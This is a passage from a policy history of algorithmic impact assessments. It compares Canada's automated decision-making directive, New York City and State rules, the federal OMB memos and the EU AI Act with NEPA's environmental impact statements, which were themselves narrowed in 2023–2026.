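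How much protection the official would provide is uncertain. Mabkhout points out that people tend to trust a computer's output because it seems neutral and scientific, and that the directive does not address this. An officer with hundreds of files to clear might simply accept each recommendation.

A Level IV system needs approval from the ministers on the Treasury Board, who can refuse to let it operate. NEPA has no equivalent rule. Few systems are likely to need this approval, though, because a system that receives the mitigation discount stays at Level IV only if its original risk score is about 89% or higher.

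The immigration department, for example, published an assessment that assigned Level II to software that sorts applications for visitor visas made outside Canada. The software identifies routine applications and can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, leaving an officer to check for other problems, such as a criminal record. It sends more complicated cases to officers for a full review and cannot refuse anyone.

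That result is easier to defend for software that can approve applications but not refuse them than for the benefit software. Sorting can still disadvantage people whose applications don't look routine, since they may wait longer and face closer scrutiny. The 2024 review proposed a question about this kind of effect, asking departments to rate the impact on people whom a system wrongly included or overlooked.

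### Fixed questions and open ones

Selbst returned to impact assessments in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), which compared open-ended studies like the EIS with questionnaires like Canada's. He objected that fixed questions cannot reveal harms that the form's writers did not foresee, and that they cannot show why a team chose one design over another.

If the benefit software learns from records of single medical examinations, it might treat people unfairly when their condition varies greatly from day to day. The department could truthfully answer that its data are accurate and represent every age group and region, and the problem would never come up. If the department had to answer an open question about who might do badly under the system and why it chose those records, a doctor or claimant would at least have something to object to.

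Besides ticking boxes on the Canadian form, departments describe the project and explain why they want to automate it. Peer reviewers can look further, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests that departments tell reviewers about the other models the department considered. This information comes closest to the design reasons that Selbst wanted. But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, and it can publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review. The Secretariat encourages the department to publish a response to the reviewers' criticisms, but doesn't require one.

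There is still a good case for fixed questions. A small department can answer 106 of them without hiring consultants to write hundreds of pages, and it learns at once what it has to do. Outsiders can compare a visa system with a benefit system because both departments answered the same questions. With a standard form, a department also knows when it has finished, which removes one of the reasons an EIS grows so long.

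A government could combine the two approaches by requiring a short form for every system and an open study for the most serious ones. NEPA similarly divides reviews into short assessments and full statements. Canada's higher impact levels add safeguards and reviewers, but the department still answers the same questionnaire.

### Publication and enforcement

The form is easier to complete, but few assessments have been published. Mabkhout counted 32 on the Open Government Portal in 2026, six years after compliance became compulsory. By comparison, the government's public AI register lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions.

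The difference doesn't measure how often departments have broken the rules, because the register includes systems that they are still exploring or developing and many others that don't help make decisions about people. The directive also covers software that doesn't use AI, which may not be on the register. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many systems the directive covers. Mabkhout concludes that the directive's effects have been fairly limited so far and thinks that weak legal force has probably contributed to the slow pace.

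The best-known case of a missing assessment involved the Department of National Defence. The Globe and Mail reported in February 2021 that the department had used AI services to assess candidates in a recruitment drive for executives without completing an algorithmic impact assessment. It is debatable whether this broke the directive, which until 2023 covered only services to clients outside the government. If hiring counted as an internal service, the directive did not apply. The 2023 amendments extended it to internal services, and the Secretariat's announcement gave hiring as an example.

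The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance with the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board has considerable power in principle, since departments need its approval for their funding. The 2023 version of the directive allowed the Board to use any measure available under the Financial Administration Act, the law on federal spending. Mabkhout expects that in practice only the responsible assistant deputy minister would be held to account, and only if somebody chose to impose a penalty.

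The 2023 text made the Chief Information Officer responsible for issuing guidance and maintaining the questionnaire, but did not mention checking that departments complied. The fourth review proposed adding that task. Before each launch, a senior official would send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive, and the Secretariat would publish a yearly overview. This would be useful, but the summaries would still come from the departments that wanted to use the software.

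### What Canada left out of NEPA

Canada's questionnaire has no real equivalent of the comparison of alternatives that is central to an EIS. A department has to explain why it wants to automate a decision and what benefits it expects, but it doesn't have to compare its chosen system with a simpler one or with hiring more staff. The 2024 proposals included a question about whether clients, journalists or auditors had complained about the existing service, which would give readers part of the baseline that NEPA's no-action alternative provides. But such complaints wouldn't show that the department's software was the best way to improve the service.

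There is no public comment period either. The form has four questions about consultation, including whom the department consulted and what concerns they raised, but the public has no right to see a draft or receive a reply. The Secretariat did consult on the directive itself, in a survey from November 2024 to January 2025. That survey concerned the general rules, whereas notice and comment under NEPA, like the comment stage in AI Now's proposal, concerns a particular project.

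The directive also does not give the public a way to challenge an assessment, though AI Now had wanted it to. In Canadian law, directives are mainly instructions from the government to its own officials. According to Mabkhout, they generally create no rights for outsiders, and courts do not penalise officials for disobeying them. Judges may still examine how officials applied a directive when someone contests a particular decision.

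Someone refused by the benefit software could therefore appeal through the ordinary routes, which the department would have to explain to them. They could argue that the decision was unreasonable or discriminatory. But they would have to wait until the software had affected them, and winning would not necessarily make the department correct its assessment or change the system for everyone else.

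## The United States and Europe since 2018

AI Now first recommended its plan to a task force that New York City had just created. Local Law 49 of 2018 required the task force to advise on which automated decision systems the city should regulate, how to explain their decisions, how to test them for unequal effects, what to do about any harm, and what to publish and archive. These topics covered much of AI Now's proposal, but the law let agencies ignore the advice and did not require them to disclose trade secrets or anything that might interfere with police work.

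### New York City's task force

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had 17 members and three chairs, all unpaid. The chairs were city officials. The members included academics, campaigners, and people from the police, the schools and the social services department.

The members disagreed from the first meetings about what counted as an automated decision system. The law defined it as any computerised algorithm that made decisions or helped someone make them. Read literally, that included a spreadsheet a clerk used to add up a column. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad so that it covered every important system, while others thought this would make the serious cases hard to pick out. After many months they still could not agree, so they recommended criteria for ranking systems by priority, such as how much a system could affect someone's liberty or finances.

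Task force members also disagreed about whether to look at real systems. Some thought they had to see what the city was using before they could advise on it. Others worried about privacy, security and vendors' secrets, and doubted that they could identify which tools met the definition. The task force eventually reviewed four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. AI Now's plan began with disclosure, and the task force's experience supports that order, since its members had to write rules for systems that most of them had never seen.

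The task force's report of November 2019 recommended a central office to guide agencies. Agencies would report their highest-priority systems to the office, publish what the law and security allowed, and check those systems for unequal effects. They would also consult affected communities, unless this conflicted with "the efficient operation of government". Members disagreed about whether the office should have enforcement powers, so the report gave it none. The task force, which had collected more than 400 suggestions, admitted that it sometimes chose vaguer wording to reach consensus.

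AI Now published a competing account a month later. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) set out the history of the process and made separate recommendations, with endorsements from outside organisations and individuals.

### What the city did next

Mayor Bill de Blasio acted on part of the advice at once. *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2019) announced an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, who would write guidelines for agencies. The post lasted just over two years, until a 2022 order from the Mayor's Office, by then under Eric Adams, abolished it and gave the work to the city's technology office.

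New York City's Local Law 35 of 2021 requires agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use each year. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, lists 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. Another 39 agencies reported none. The rise probably reflects both more software and better reporting, and the totals do not separate the two.

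One register entry describes software that the children's services agency has used since 2018 to predict which children under investigation are most likely to suffer physical or sexual abuse. A quality team can review only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and the software puts the riskiest cases at the top of the team's list. The entry describes the software's training data and purpose, and states that investigators never see the scores. It gives no error rate and no comparison between racial groups, so a parent could not tell from it whether the software singles out some families unfairly. Unlike a register, an impact assessment would have to address that question.

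The city council came much closer to AI Now's plan in November 2025, when it voted 48–0 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), a page on the bill-tracking site intro.nyc, the office would assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take the public's comments and complaints, and carry out "corrective action". It would also send a summary of its assessments to the council and the mayor. The bill appears as Local Law 188 in intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* (2025). The New York City Council (2025) described a companion bill under which the office would publish a list of the AI systems it had assessed, which would at least tell residents which assessments to ask for.

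Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counted this as at least the city's third attempt in six years. The new office is safer than the old officer in one respect, because the council created it by law and a mayor cannot abolish it by order. It still needs staff and cooperation from agencies, and the city's recent record is mixed. McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported that the state comptroller found the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on its use of AI.

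### Federal agencies' own AI

The federal government made assessments compulsory in 2024. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage themselves, issued memorandum M-24-10 under President Biden. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Despite the new title, Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stressed how much of the old system remained, including the assessments. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared the two memos and found several protections missing from the second:

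| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI that needs an assessment | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Independent reviewer | The agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board | Anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Public notice | Required, in plain language | No specific requirement |
| Right to opt out | For rights-impacting AI | Only in pilots, when possible |
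| Pilot projects | No special exemption | Exempt if small, short and approved by the chief AI officer |

An agency must now assess an AI system before deploying it if the system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. Langevin cites Medicare's WISeR model as a worrying use. It is a plan to test whether AI and other technology can speed up advance approval for some treatments. The system would be high-impact if its output largely determined whether a patient got the treatment, even if a human signed the refusal. The agency could argue that the system was not high-impact if the output were only a minor factor. For uses on OMB's list of presumed high-impact AI, an official must make that argument in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

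The memo covers systems already in use, which Canada's directive mostly does not. But it excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a crude points system for rejecting benefit claims could go unassessed. It also excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to carry out the assessments.

The assessment must state the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. The agency must also compare the expected benefit with its existing process and consider the effects of not using AI. This restores part of NEPA's no-action alternative, which AI Now and Canada had both left out. The comparison is still narrower than the one in an EIS, because the agency does not have to consider different software or a non-technical solution. An internal reviewer comments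 on the document, and then a named official signs to accept the risk.

An agency that hasn't followed these practices must stop using the system. It must also stop if it cannot properly reduce the risk, a substantive limit that NEPA never had. But the agency decides whether it has reduced the risk enough, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations.

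Outsiders have few ways to contest that judgement. M-25-21 directs agencies to let the public submit feedback "where appropriate" and to give people a human review and a chance to appeal against harmful decisions. Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of AI uses and summaries of waivers and exemptions, but the memo does not require them to publish the assessments. It also creates no rights for the public, so a patient could not rely on it alone to sue over a poor assessment, whereas a neighbour can sue over a poor EIS.

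Agencies had until April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems complied. Most had published plans for doing so by autumn 2025, and Langevin examined four of these plans. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington expected to need no waivers, while the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had any. The Department of Labor had designed an assessment form, but its completed assessments did not appear to be public. The offender supervision agency was still working out its procedures. Taylor's study of NEPA would suggest that agencies like this one are the most worrying, because they have few specialists to ask awkward questions.

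Agencies had complied poorly with earlier federal AI policies. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the required actions. Nearly half of agencies had not published the inventories they owed, even though they were known to use machine learning.

### New York State and the European Union

New York State briefly had a stricter rule on paper. The LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, required state agencies to assess automated systems that affected people's benefits, rights or safety, and to repeat the assessment at least every two years. An agency had to test for bias, publish the assessment with any necessary redactions, and stop using a system that the assessment found to be discriminatory. The act included no formal comment stage. An amendment in early 2025 turned the act largely into a disclosure law, with a state inventory of AI systems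 and published lists of the software agencies use in employment decisions.

The European Parliament's research service published a study in 2019 that built on AI Now's proposal and recommended assessments for public bodies. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a version of the idea. Public bodies and companies providing public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most kinds of high-risk AI. The same requirement applies to banks that use AI to score people's credit and insurers that use it to price life or health cover.

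The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how people will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The organisation sends the results to a national regulator. Most public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database, although police and migration authorities use a section closed to the public. The act's preamble suggests consulting affected groups, but the act does not require this or a comparison of alternatives.

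Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, a bad assessment does not itself block a system, but regulators have separate powers to restrict or withdraw dangerous AI. Those powers could give the assessment more force than most American ones have, if regulators read it. There is no record to judge yet. The EU has postponed the start of the duty to carry out assessments from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

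### From agencies to companies

Tenants at the Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn raised concerns with New York's task force about technology in private housing. The task force could advise only on the city's own systems, but it noted that a bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would apply to companies. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the bill in 2019. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to require large companies to assess their high-risk systems for inaccuracy, bias and threats to privacy.

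Companies could have kept those assessments secret. A rewritten bill in 2022 would have made them send the commission yearly summaries, some of which would go into a public database. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2023 and 2025, but Congress has not passed any version.

Public agencies already have to give reasons for many of their decisions, and outsiders can request their records. Moving the duty to companies places it on organisations that are not used to either, and a company's frank account of how its hiring software disadvantages older applicants could become evidence against it in court.

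In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst argued that companies would absorb an assessment rule into their existing ways of managing legal risk. Lawyers and compliance staff would shape the questions, and engineers would learn to produce documents that protected the firm. He drew on research showing that employers often responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up policies and offices that looked like compliance, and that courts came to accept them as compliance. If he is right, an assessment may do little to change how a company designs its hiring software.

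Selbst still supported the assessments because he thought they would also help lawmakers write better rules in the future. Regulators know little about how companies build these systems, what tests are practical or where design choices go wrong. Even a defensive document would show them what firms had weighed and what those firms considered normal, and a legislature could draw on that knowledge.

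This defence depends on regulators getting enough detail to learn from. The 2019 bill would not have given them that detail, since companies could keep everything to themselves. The later version does better, although a summary edited by a firm's lawyers may contain little about the options its engineers rejected. Selbst's reply also means that people harmed by current software would have to wait for future regulation.

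### How NEPA itself was narrowed

NEPA's own requirements were shrinking while governments were adapting it to software. Congress began in 2023 with the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which put CEQ's widely ignored limits of 150 and 300 pages into the statute and gave agencies two years to finish an EIS. An agency can extend the deadline after consulting the project's sponsor, and a sponsor can go to court if the agency misses it. Citations and appendices don't count towards the page limit, so an agency that fears a lawsuit can still produce a very long document by moving material into appendices.

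The Supreme Court then tried to reduce the fear of lawsuits. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal rail regulator had written an EIS of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it had not adequately studied the extra drilling the line would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast. All eight participating justices voted to reverse, holding that the regulator did not have to study those effects. The majority also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement should cover and in how much detail.

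The majority's reasoning resembles Karkkainen's 2002 diagnosis. The majority said strict judicial review had led "litigation-averse agencies" to spend ever more time writing ever longer statements. Three justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds, saying that the regulator had no power to reject the railway because of what others might do with the oil. Environmental groups had argued that more drilling was a foreseeable result of a railway built to carry oil, and that omitting it from the impact statement would hide one of the project's main effects from the public.

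In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had told the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) to write NEPA regulations binding on other agencies. CEQ withdrew the regulations the next month through an interim rule, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. CEQ's main reason was that NEPA's text makes it an adviser, so without the president's order it had no authority to bind other agencies. A federal appeals court had suggested much the same in November 2024, although neither side in that case had raised the point.

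Supporters of the withdrawal told CEQ that each agency could now fit its reviews to its own work, and that opponents of development had used the old process to delay useful infrastructure. Critics said the rules had coordinated environmental protection across the government since 1978 and that removing them would cause uncertainty and harm. They also objected that the withdrawal took effect only 15 days after comments closed. CEQ received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and made no changes to the withdrawal rule. It said it had not been required to ask for comments.

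For anyone copying NEPA, the replacement procedures matter more than the argument over CEQ's authority. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program tracks them in a timeline. In mid-2025 many agencies issued new procedures, some only as non-binding guidance, that tended to make publishing a draft EIS optional and to limit public comment. CEQ had also advised agencies to consider the option of taking no action only where that was "feasible". Where a draft is optional, a highway agency could wait until its study of the wetland bypass from the first part of this history was final before publishing it. Residents could still comment earlier, because the 2023 act requires an agency to invite comments on effects and alternatives when it announces an EIS. But they could no longer count on seeing the agency's analysis in time to correct it.

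A law that Congress passed in July 2025 lets sponsors pay for a faster review. In April 2026 CEQ changed its guidance on categorical exclusions. CEQ had expected an agency that based a new exclusion on past reviews to monitor finished projects and check that the reviews' predictions were correct. The new guidance drops that check, which is the opposite of what Karkkainen wanted.

The statute still requires an EIS and a study of feasible alternatives. The Harvard timeline, which runs to the end of June 2026, lists no law or ruling that restores CEQ's regulations. Its latest entry records that CEQ withdrew another 18 guidance documents, some dating from 1976.
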